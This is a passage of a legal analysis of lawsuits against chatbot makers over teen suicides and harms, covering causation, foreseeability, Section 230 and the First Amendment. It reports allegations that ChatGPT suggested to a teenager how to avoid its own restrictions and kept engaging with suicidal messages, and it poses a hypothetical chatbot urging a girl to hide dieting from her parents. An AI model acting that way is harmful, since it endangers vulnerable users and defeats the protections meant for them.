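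Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. They share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text, but each state sued in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as false claims of safety, many directed at parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to make users dependent and of collecting children's data without proper consent. All nine suits against OpenAI are at an early stage.

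States have less to prove about cause than families do. Under most consumer protection laws, a state has to prove that the company misled the public, but not that a chatbot caused a particular child's death. The penalties normally go to the state, so a family still has to bring its own suit to be compensated. But any internal documents that become public in a state's case could help the families.

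### Would the child have died anyway?

Lawyers call the traditional test of cause, whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, the but-for test.

What the family must prove about causation depends on what it says the company did wrong. The Raines need to show that Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had kept the safeguards they say OpenAI removed, not that he would have lived without ChatGPT. If the missing safeguard is an alert to parents, a psychiatrist could testify that suicidal crises are often brief and that an interruption can save a life. If it is a warning on the sign-up page, causation would be harder to prove, because many teenagers would have clicked past it.

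California juries decide whether the defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, a law firm's summary of *Raine*, lists this among the questions still to be decided. A substantial factor must contribute more than trivially, but it need not be the only or main cause. OpenAI therefore cannot win merely by showing that Adam was already depressed. But conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so juries usually still have to decide whether it would have. The main exception is when two causes operated and either alone would have been enough to cause the harm.

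Statistics alone may not show that a chatbot caused a particular death. Suppose that heavy chatbot use raised the suicide rate among similar teenagers from 10 to 15 in every 100,000. The chatbot would account for five of those 15 deaths, or one third. On that evidence alone, a jury could not find that the chatbot more likely than not caused any particular death. The rate would have to more than double before the probability that the chatbot caused a given death passed one half. Some courts have applied this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. Researchers have no settled estimate of how much chatbot use changes the suicide rate, and the families' evidence is mostly about individuals.

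### Was the harm foreseeable?

The harm must also be of a kind that the company could reasonably have foreseen. The families point to OpenAI's instructions on how its model should respond to suicidal users, since a company that writes such instructions has evidently foreseen such users. OpenAI has also publicly acknowledged that its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended" in sensitive situations. Amaurie Lacey's family calls his death a "foreseeable consequence" of OpenAI's decisions, The Express Tribune reports.

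In *Garcia*, Character.AI compared itself to the musician Ozzy Osbourne. A family sued Osbourne in the 1980s, saying that their son had taken his own life after listening to the song "Suicide Solution". In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected the claim, partly because the death was not a reasonably foreseeable result of the record. The comparison is flawed because Osbourne recorded the same words for every listener and could not know who was listening, whereas a chatbot composes its reply to a particular person, who may have just written that he wants to die.

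OpenAI has a stronger argument when the user harms someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University because it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument would be much weaker in *Raine* if the logs show, as his parents say, that Adam repeatedly described his intentions.

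### The old rule about suicide

For a long time, American courts generally treated suicide as a "superseding cause", a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation. Even if a defendant's carelessness had driven someone to despair, courts treated the person's own decision as the cause of death. Many states still have this rule, but courts have made exceptions to it.

One exception to the general rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation applies when the defendant caused a mental illness so severe that the person could not resist the impulse to die. Plaintiffs who allege that a chatbot produced delusions will probably rely on it. It fits *Raine* less well, because OpenAI can point to messages in which Adam seems to weigh his decision. His parents would need psychiatric evidence that he could no longer control his actions.

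California courts have also allowed claims where the defendant meant to cause serious distress and the distress led to the suicide. A family would have to prove that people at the company intended the distress, and careless design would not be enough.

Hospitals and jails can be liable for a suicide because they have custody of people they know to be at risk, and preventing suicide is part of their job. OpenAI will say that it has no such relationship with its users. It can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no legal duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. The families can reply that the pastors in *Nally* were accused of failing to prevent a death, while ChatGPT allegedly helped cause one. This difference may decide several cases, because a court that sees only a failure to prevent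 a death is likely to rule for OpenAI.

Many modern courts apply a simpler rule, under which suicide does not break the chain of causation if the risk of suicide is what made the defendant's conduct careless. This rule favours the families most, because their central complaint is that OpenAI removed protections against suicide.

California also makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. Four of the original suits, including the Lacey family's, use that law to support their negligence claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence if the law was meant to prevent the harm that occurred. The difficulty is proving that the aid or encouragement was deliberate. Massachusetts' highest court accepted in 2019 that words alone can cause a suicide, when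 it upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. But she knew what she was doing, whereas a plaintiff suing OpenAI would have to trace the chatbot's replies to a deliberate choice by somebody at the company.

In Emma's case against Google this rule matters less, because she survived and her parents are suing mainly over her illness.

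### How far the companies' answers go

The companies' most serious defence is that the user was already ill, which gives the jury another explanation for the death. But it is not a complete defence, because injury law requires defendants to take their victims as they find them. A company that worsens an existing illness is liable for the harm it adds. If Adam had thought about suicide for years and survived, his parents can argue that something changed in his last months. OpenAI can respond that adolescent depression often worsens without any outside cause.

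As a result, juries may hear a good deal about family life. Families who sue over chatbots should expect disputes over this evidence like the one in the California social media trials. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the companies and the teenagers suing them argued in September about whether jurors should hear allegations of domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

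OpenAI's terms of use are a weaker defense. They required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. But minors can usually cancel their contracts, and a wrongful death claim in California belongs to the parents, who may never have agreed to the terms. Misuse defeats a product claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will struggle to call teenage use unforeseeable when, as the states point out, it gave its app an age rating of 12+ or 13+.

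Whether it helps OpenAI that a user bypassed its safeguards depends on how hard that was. A jury may blame a user who needed technical skill and persistence, but if a teenager only had to give a different reason for asking, the safeguard was arguably defective. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT suggested to Adam how to avoid its restrictions.

OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help is good evidence that the safeguards worked some of the time, but its value depends on whether those messages ended the discussion after giving a crisis line or went on to answer the question. The parents say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. That number is evidence of what OpenAI could have known, but it doesn't show that stopping the conversations would have saved him. The family needs medical experts to show that.

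### The child's own share of the blame

A jury can also divide responsibility among the company, the child, the parents and others. Courts judge a child's conduct against that of a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience, so a 14-year-old who trusts a chatbot has not necessarily been careless.

State law then determines how the division of blame affects the award. In California, a family can recover damages even if the child bears most of the blame, but the award shrinks by the child's share. Under a 2023 Florida law, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame for an injury generally recovers nothing in a negligence case. If *Garcia* had gone to trial and the jury had put 51% of the blame on Sewell, his mother might have received no damages. That risk gave her a reason to settle, and the prospect of a large verdict gave the companies one.

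Some courts refuse to blame a suicidal person at all when the defendant had a duty to protect against suicide. They reason that a hospital, for example, cannot defend itself by pointing to the act it was supposed to prevent. If the San Francisco judge accepts that OpenAI had such a duty, the families can ask for the same rule to apply.

### Why the chat logs matter

A chatbot case usually has a dated record of both sides of the conversation, whereas in ordinary suicide cases witnesses try to reconstruct what the person was thinking. A psychiatrist can see when the user first mentioned suicide, what the chatbot replied, and whether the user's next message was calmer or more desperate. The Raines' message counts and OpenAI's referral count come from the same conversations. Either side can choose a misleading extract, so the jury will probably need to read long passages in order.

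Some families have trouble getting the chat logs. Lebanese police took Mathias Habib's devices, and his family says it went three months without information. Emma's parents allege that Google is withholding her transcripts. Courts can order companies to hand over logs, and some have. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI a few days to produce a man's chat logs to a woman who said he was stalking her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The previous November, a federal judge in a copyright case ordered the company to produce 20 million anonymised logs despite its privacy objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

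Besides the transcripts, a family needs to know which model was running, what standing instructions it had, and what the company's detection software recorded about each message. Only the company has most of this information, and it must preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. If the company has kept the old model, an expert could give that model the same messages with the missing safeguards restored and compare the replies. The comparison would be good evidence of a defect and of what the child would have read instead, but a jury would still have to decide what he would have done after reading it.

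## Whether Section 230 covers text that an AI system writes

A company sued over harm to a student can ask the judge to dismiss the case under Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for third-party content. If the judge agrees, the case ends before anyone argues about cause, and even a family with a complete chat log can't show it to a jury. The defence is strong if the child followed a link to someone else's web page, but probably weak if the company's own model wrote the words. No American appeal court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text written by a company's own model.

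### The statute

Section 230 grew out of two conflicting New York decisions about early online services (Cistulli, *Generative AI Meets Section 230*). In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court declined to hold a service liable for a defamatory newsletter that it carried but had not reviewed. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state court held another service liable as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Together, the decisions gave companies a reason not to moderate at all, since a service that removed some offensive posts could become liable for the ones it missed.

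Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote the provision that Congress passed in response. Its main sentence, subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) of *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

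The important words in Section 230 for AI cases are "another" and "in part". "Another" means that a service has no protection for what it creates itself, and "in part" means that two parties can both be responsible for creating the same text. Cox (2022), in *Section 230 Retrospective*, describes the basic principle as liability for whoever creates illegal content, including a platform complicit in creating or developing it.

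Courts interpreted Section 230 broadly early on. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to hold AOL liable for malicious anonymous posts about a man, even though he had repeatedly complained to the company.

A school district can use the defence too, because the statute's definition of an online service includes services that libraries and educational institutions offer. In *Kathleen R. v. City of Livermore* (2001), a California appeal court held that Section 230 barred a mother's state-law claims against the city over sexual images her 12-year-old son had downloaded on a public library's computers.

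### The *Barnes* test and material contribution

Federal courts in California and the other western states apply a test from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a case about fake profiles that a woman's former boyfriend posted. A company has the defence only if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and another information content provider supplied that information. Section 230 is an affirmative defence, so the company has the burden of showing that it applies, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirmed in a case about scam advertisements.

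Anyone who runs a website, a search engine or a chatbot can nearly always show that they provide an interactive computer service, so the disputes are about whether the claim treats them as a publisher and whether someone else provided the information.

*Design-Based Lawsuits Against Platform Companies Reveal Fault Lines*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, compares two duties of a newspaper editor. One is a publisher's duty not to print a libel. The other is the ordinary duty not to hit people with a rolled-up newspaper, which has nothing to do with publishing. Section 230 blocks only claims based on the first kind of duty. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, looks at what the alleged duty would require the company to do. If the company could comply only by monitoring third-party content, Section 230 bars the claim.

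The leading case on who counts as the source of online information is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site, which matched people looking for housemates, made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and give their preferences for a housemate on the same points. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory answers because it wrote the questions, supplied the menu of replies, and used them to decide who saw which listing. But the site kept its Section 230 protection for an open comment box where users could type anything.

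Under the resulting material contribution test, a service loses the defence if it helped create what makes the content unlawful. Correcting spelling or trimming for length is not enough. The court gave the example of an editor who removes the word "not" from a user's message that somebody did *not* steal an artwork, turning an innocent sentence into a libel. Roommates.com lost the defence but won the case in 2012, when the same court held that the housing laws did not apply to the choice of a housemate.

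### Claims about a company's own design

Lawyers for injured children often avoid Section 230 by suing over how a product works. The model for these claims is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in a car crash in Wisconsin shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The car had reached 123 miles per hour. Their parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour, and that Snap knew or should have known this.

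The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue. The duty to design a reasonably safe product applies to manufacturers generally, and Snap could have met it without changing or removing anything its users posted. Snap also made the filter and the reward system itself, so they were not information from someone else.

Since then judges have had to separate design choices from publishing choices, often within a single lawsuit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did this feature by feature in her *Order granting and denying in part* of November 2023, in the federal litigation over social media and young people. She held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and about algorithms that select posts to keep users engaged. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and filters that alter a user's appearance. The distinction is hard to apply in close cases. For example, she allowed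 a claim that the companies gave users no way to limit their own time, but not a claim that they should have set limits by default.

Some courts have gone further in the families' favour. Massachusetts' highest court ruled in April 2026, in the state's suit against Meta, that Section 230 did not block claims about the design of Instagram. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) says the ruling severely limits the statute's protection in Massachusetts and may end it.

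In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that Section 230 barred claims that Apple had been negligent in using less effective tools to detect images of child abuse. Swift (2026), in *Apple defeats CSAM claims as US judge says Section 230 bars complaint*, reports that the judge felt she had no choice but to dismiss them, despite the "profound cruelty" the plaintiffs had endured.

### *M.C.* and *Z.G.*, the school Chromebook cases

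The EdTech Law Center, which also represents Emma's family, brought two earlier suits against Google over what children accessed on school laptops (Nhando 2026, *Meta Verdict Sharpens EdTech Litigation Against Google’s Chromebooks*).

A Utah family filed *M.C. v. Google* in federal court in California in October 2025. They allege that their child found pornography through a school Chromebook and became addicted to it, and that Google's design choices, which served its data collection business, made this foreseeable. The complaint in *Z.G. v. Google*, filed in California state court in June 2025, alleges that a ten-year-old girl used her school Chromebook to reach the chat platform Discord, where an anonymous predator sexually victimised her. It also alleges that Google shipped the laptops with "virtually unrestricted" internet access by default. Both complaints allege that Google marketed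 the devices to districts as safe.

Nhando argued in April that the cases had become materially stronger. In March, a Santa Fe jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta over child safety, and a day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. Both plaintiffs sued over the companies' own conduct rather than users' posts.

At the 2 July hearing in *M.C.*, the judge told the parties she would probably dismiss the case because Section 230 seemed to bar the claims, as Dinzeo reported. No written order had been publicly reported by early December, so her view remains preliminary. It is understandable, because the child was allegedly harmed by what the pornographic sites published, and a duty to keep such pages off a school laptop looks much like a duty to screen third-party content. The family's best answer is that the device was defective because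 it was sold for children with its filters off, whichever pages they visit.

*Z.G.* faces the same difficulty, since the predator's messages were also third-party content. Nhando described the case as active in April. It may have a better chance in state court, because California's courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of a federal statute.

The marketing claims could survive even if the design claims fail. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024), a case about a boy who died by suicide after anonymous bullying, the Ninth Circuit barred the product claims but allowed the claim that the app had falsely promised to unmask and ban bullies. A general assurance of safety is harder to sue over. In September 2026 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe, but gave the plaintiffs leave to amend, according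 to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. A family suing over a school product would therefore do better to rely on a specific promise, such as one that a filter would block certain material for children under 13.

### The case against immunity for generated output

Strangers created the harmful material in *M.C.* and *Z.G.*, but usually no third party writes the replies that a language model generates. A search engine finds a sentence that someone wrote, whereas a language model builds its answer piece by piece and may produce a sentence that no one has written before. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, said that immunity often still applies when AI extracts quotations and snippets, but that a chatbot's personalised reply looks far more like "authored speech" (Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for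 misinformation*).

The company also influences the reply by choosing the training data, rewarding some kinds of answer during training, and writing standing instructions. If the Raines are right that OpenAI changed its instructions on how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, OpenAI would have difficulty denying that it was responsible "in part" for what ChatGPT then wrote to their son.

Wyden and Cox, who wrote Section 230, both opposed extending its protection to chatbots in 2023, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* also reports Cox's view. Judges give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it, so Cox's opinion matters mainly because his argument relies on the statute's words.

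Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. GZERO Media's *Section 230 Won’t Be a Savior for Generative AI* reports that he suggested the law would not protect chatbots. He reasoned that a program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, which are among the things the statute says protected software may do. But he made the remark while setting up a question to a lawyer, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so the remark hints at one justice's thinking but is not binding.

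When a Senate subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about Section 230 in May 2023, he appeared to distance generative AI companies from broad reliance on it, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. His testimony was about policy and does not stop OpenAI from using Section 230 as a defence.

### The case for immunity

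Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT. In her view, a model produces no text until a user prompts it, and it then predicts words based on text that other people wrote. On this view, the user and those earlier writers provide the information, and the company supplies only software.

Some older decisions support this argument. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's search results ran together fragments of a legal index, so that a man's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child", though he had no connection with any such case. A federal appeal court held that Section 230 protected Google, because this automated trimming did not make it the creator of the text. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), another appeal court held that Section 230 protected search engines that had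 turned scam locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map, even though the pins presented the addresses in a new form.

But in those cases Google was passing on, however clumsily, what others had supplied. The people whose writing trained a chatbot did not write the reply that a particular child received. A human ghostwriter also learned language from other people's books and writes what a client requests, but we would still say the ghostwriter had a part in creating the result.

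Companies also argue that their tools are neutral. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer in Oklahoma, told Nolan that some courts protect a company whose algorithm treats all content alike, and that an AI company might claim the same protection for a system that only processes what users type. Walke thinks the statute's text supports the opposite conclusion, because the company owns the code and the product. If a developer has trained a chatbot to answer a message about suicide differently from one about geometry, the chatbot is also not neutral about its subject in the way a sorting algorithm can be.

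The argument that an AI system is a neutral tool is stronger when the user supplies the harmful idea. Suppose a student asks a model for a story accusing a named classmate of theft, then posts it. The student chose the victim and the accusation, so the company can argue that it contributed no more than a word processor would. The classmate's family would reply that the model invented the details that made the accusation believable, and a court could side with either.

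Another argument for coverage relies on the definition of "access software provider", which includes makers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" and so seems to cover a tool that summarises web pages. However, this definition only helps a company show that it provides an interactive computer service, which hardly anyone disputes. The company still has to show that the information came from somebody else.

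Cistulli argues that broadly removing Section 230 protection would burden start-ups most, and recalls the Ninth Circuit's warning in *Roommates.com* of "death by ten thousand duck-bites", meaning many small lawsuits. Companies that feared liability might also stop their models from discussing health, sex or grief, and some teenagers would lose a source of help. The worry about start-ups is realistic for education vendors, many of which license a model that they cannot retrain. But a developer has far more control over its model than a social network has over millions of strangers, and newspapers have always been answerable for what they print. Cistulli proposes obligations that grow with a company's size and the riskiness of its product. Congress would have to enact them, because judges cannot define "creation" differently for small companies under the current text.

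### What courts have decided

The closest ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Investors lost money in a scheme that used Facebook and Instagram to promote a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images to go with an advertiser's message. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided all the offending content (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

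Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this on 24 March 2026. He accepted that the tool needed the scammers' "inspiration" to produce its wording, but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta". *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) highlights Seeborg's distinction between structuring what users provide, which Section 230 allows, and creating the information itself. On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, Seeborg dismissed a nearly identical suit that alleged only that Meta's algorithms spread the scam advertisements more widely.

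Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover new material from a model but may cover text that the model copies word for word from its sources or its user. If other courts agree, most chatbot conversations would fall outside Section 230. But *Bouck* is only a trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss.

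Companies that use AI only to moderate content seem safer. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same federal district court held that a platform kept its protection when it used AI for moderation, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). A vendor whose software uses AI to block web pages could cite that decision. In August, the law firm described the status of chatbots and AI summaries as an "issue of first impression", meaning that no court had yet settled it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarises their view that judges are becoming more reluctant to apply the statute to generative AI at the dismissal stage. Blavin represents defendants in the social media litigation, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate that reluctance.

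A defamation case in Delaware might have tested the Section 230 defence but has not yet done so. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google because its Bard chatbot, which preceded Gemini, allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault against him. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. She acknowledged "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary defamation precedents. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports no argument about Section 230 in her 36-page decision. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026), published by one of Starbuck's law firms, argues that the statute does not protect the new technology.

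### Why companies have been slow to use the defence

Character.AI never raised Section 230 as a defence in *Garcia*, according to Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that worked on the case. He took this as a sign that the company thought the defence would probably fail. OpenAI also did not rely on Section 230 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a radio host brought after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law.

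OpenAI has kept the defence available, however, by listing Section 230 in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit. Defendants usually list every defence they might want, to avoid losing the right to use it, so the listing is weak evidence of how hard OpenAI will press the point. If OpenAI does press it, the judge in the coordinated San Francisco cases could issue the first direct ruling on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies to a child.

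The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* offers a reason why AI companies hesitate to invoke Section 230. While the question is undecided, they can hope for protection from both Section 230 and the First Amendment. If they ask a court to rule, they could lose both, and they can often win on other grounds. This explanation is plausible, although a company might also leave out Section 230 simply because its lawyers expect to lose.

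### Three outputs on one school laptop

Suppose a 13-year-old girl uses Google Search on a school laptop to ask about losing weight. The results include a link to a page that tells teenagers extreme dieting is safe, with an AI summary of the page above the link. Later she opens the AI chat feature and writes that she hates her body, and the chatbot advises her to keep her diet secret from her parents. She becomes ill, and her family sues Google over the link, the summary and the chatbot's advice.

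Google would very probably defeat the claim over the link. It provides an interactive computer service, somebody else wrote the page, and a duty not to display the page would treat Google as its publisher. The family might cite *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's unprompted recommendation of a dangerous video to a ten-year-old. But the court suggested the result might have been different if the child had searched for the video, as the girl in this example did.

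The summary is a much harder case. If it quotes the page and names it, Google can rely on *O'Kroley* and argue that everything harmful came from the page's author. But if the page said that the diet was safe only under a doctor's supervision and the summary left this out, the omission makes the advice dangerous for a child. Google's system made that omission, much like the editor who deleted "not". If a summary blends several pages into a claim that none of them contains, that claim would be even harder to attribute to their authors. Techdirt reports that a Munich court has treated AI Overviews as Google's own words under German law.

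An American judge would probably not decide on a motion to dismiss whether Section 230 covers the summary, because the answer depends on comparing the summary with its sources. The family should save screenshots of both, since they may change within days.

Google would struggle to name another information content provider for the chatbot's advice. The girl did not get the advice to hide her diet from a web page. She supplied the subject and her feelings but not the advice, and under the reasoning in *Bouck*, a prompt that inspires the output does not make the user its only author. Section 230 should not protect Google here, unless the chatbot was repeating a passage from another source. The same reasoning would apply to most of what Emma's parents allege Gemini wrote to her.

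The family could still lose part of this claim by describing it badly. If they say that Google should have read the girl's messages, recognised that she was ill and alerted an adult, Google can answer that her messages are third-party content and that Section 230 forbids a duty to monitor them. The Apple ruling would help Google. If the family says instead that Google's system gave a sick child harmful advice, the claim concerns Google's own output. Many complaints against chatbot companies include both claims, and a judge could dismiss one and keep the other.

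If the chat feature had been a vendor's tutoring product running on another company's model, each company might point to the other as the information content provider. The vendor would say that the developer's model composed the words, and the developer would say that the vendor's instructions shaped them. This is a poor strategy for both because the phrase "in whole or in part" allows each to be responsible for the same reply. A vendor that passed on the model's answers without adding instructions would have a better argument, but few education products work that way. The district has a stronger position than either company because it usually wrote none of the output and can present itself as a school that provided access to a service.

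### How late the question may come

In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit. Companies had hoped that it would excuse them from trial altogether. Meta and TikTok had appealed against Judge Gonzalez Rogers's refusal to dismiss claims by states, school districts and others. A company can normally appeal only after a final judgment, but it can appeal earlier against some rulings that deny a right not to stand trial. The judges dismissed the appeals, reasoning that Congress grants immunity from suit explicitly when it wants to and did not do so here. A federal appeal court in Denver had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

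A judge can still dismiss a case at the start under Section 230. If the judge refuses, the company usually has to go through discovery and perhaps a trial before it can appeal, unless the courts permit an earlier appeal. Discovery matters to families like Emma's because they need Google's logs and test results to prove their claims.

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, called the ruling a huge deal and argued that ending bad lawsuits early was always the point of the law. His criticism is strongest for small companies. Google can afford years of discovery, but a tutoring vendor with a dozen employees might have to settle a weak lawsuit because it could not pay for a defense.

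The ruling also allows judges to revisit the question later. Discovery could show which parts of a reply the system copied from a web page and which it composed, and a judge could then apply Section 230 only to the copied parts.

The location of the court also matters. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the federal court that now has Emma's case, but not the San Francisco state court that has the OpenAI cases. The class action against Gemini is in Texas, where the federal appeals court has read Section 230 broadly since *Doe v. MySpace* (2008). In that case, a girl joined the site at 13, and a man who contacted her through it sexually assaulted her when she was 14. The court held that the statute barred a claim that MySpace should have protected minors better. Google will cite that ruling against the Texas parents' complaints about missing safeguards. The parents can answer that the danger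 in *MySpace* came from another user, while the danger they allege comes from Google's own model.

### The cost of defeating the defence

The *Bouck* investors got past Section 230 in March but lost in June. Meta argued that if it had helped write the false advertisements, the case was about its own false statements to people buying shares, and a federal securities statute bars such state-law class actions. Judge Seeborg agreed. Goldman calls this pattern a "switcheroo", in which the argument that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 also defeats the claim.

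To defeat Section 230, an injured student's family has to argue that the chatbot's words are the company's own. The company can then claim that the First Amendment protects those words as its speech. Crowell & Moring warned companies in a second alert in August not to count on this defense, because a feature that generates new output might lose both protections. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, a report for Congress, also expect the First Amendment to protect online services less than Section 230 does.

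The plaintiffs in the suit over the Florida State University shooting argued from the outset that Section 230 does not cover ChatGPT, because it communicates directly with users rather than passively storing other people's information, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. In its September motion to dismiss, OpenAI denied that it had any duty to warn, Law360 reported. By October, a victim's widow was answering a different defence, free speech, as the title of Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* indicates.

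## The free-speech defence

A company that moves from a Section 230 defence to a First Amendment defence often has to change its argument. After playing down its part in writing the output to claim Section 230 protection, it has to treat the same output as expression, either its own or something its users are entitled to read.

### How a lawsuit becomes a free-speech case

The First Amendment restrains the government, but *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) explains why it also applies when a family sues a company. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a state exercises its power over speech when its courts award damages for speech. An Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over an advertisement that contained errors about him. Tone writes for FIRE, a free-speech organisation that supported Character.AI in *Garcia*, so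 this is an advocate's account, but *Sullivan* is settled law.

The company must then persuade the judge that a chatbot's reply is speech. It can claim the reply as its own expression, or it can rely on its users' First Amendment right to read or hear speech. Character.AI relied on its users, arguing that they may receive speech "regardless of its source", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. With this argument, a company doesn't have to show that any human meant what the model wrote, or claim authorship of terrible messages to a child.

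If the judge agrees that the output is speech, the family normally has to show that it falls into one of the few categories that the First Amendment protects weakly or not at all, such as threats, defamation or incitement. In a suicide case, incitement is the obvious candidate. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), speech advocating lawbreaking loses protection only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. Few families could meet that test. They would struggle to prove that anyone at the company wanted a child to die, and the conversations have often lasted for months, which makes imminence hard to show. Much therefore depends on whether the test applies to chatbots at all.

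### Songs, games and films

Courts have applied the incitement test, or something close to it, to older media. In *McCollum*, the Ozzy Osbourne case, the court required proof that the record was meant to bring about listeners' imminent suicide and was likely to do so. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), another California court rejected a claim by a girl whose attackers had allegedly copied a scene from a television film, because the film did not incite them. In *Watters v. TSR*, a mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. As Tone recounts, the federal appeals court feared that the only way to keep the game from every "mentally fragile" person would be to stop selling it.

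More recently, a family sued Netflix over *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide. They tried to avoid these precedents by blaming the algorithm that recommended the show to vulnerable children. The judge dismissed the case, reasoning that "without the content, there would be no claim", a sentence chatbot companies will often quote.

Plaintiffs have won where the speaker gave practical help with a particular kind of crime or urged people to act at once. Courts allowed claims against the publisher of a manual for contract killers and against a magazine that printed a gun-for-hire advertisement. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), California's Supreme Court upheld liability against a radio station whose contest sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey, causing a fatal crash. The *McCollum* court distinguished that case because the station urged its listeners on in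 real time. A chatbot that answers a distressed child within seconds is more like the radio station than the recorded music in *McCollum*.

Tone objects that a developer cannot foresee what each of millions of users will do, or check every sentence as a newspaper can, so it would respond to liability by blocking whole subjects. The point about foresight is weaker if the company's own software flagged the conversation, as the Raines say happened with their son. Blocking whole subjects would be a real loss, but the company also chose to release a product whose output it could not check.

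### What the *Garcia* court decided

Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. She agreed with Character.AI on one important point, that it could assert its users' right to receive speech, and compared it to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young men forbidden to buy its beer.

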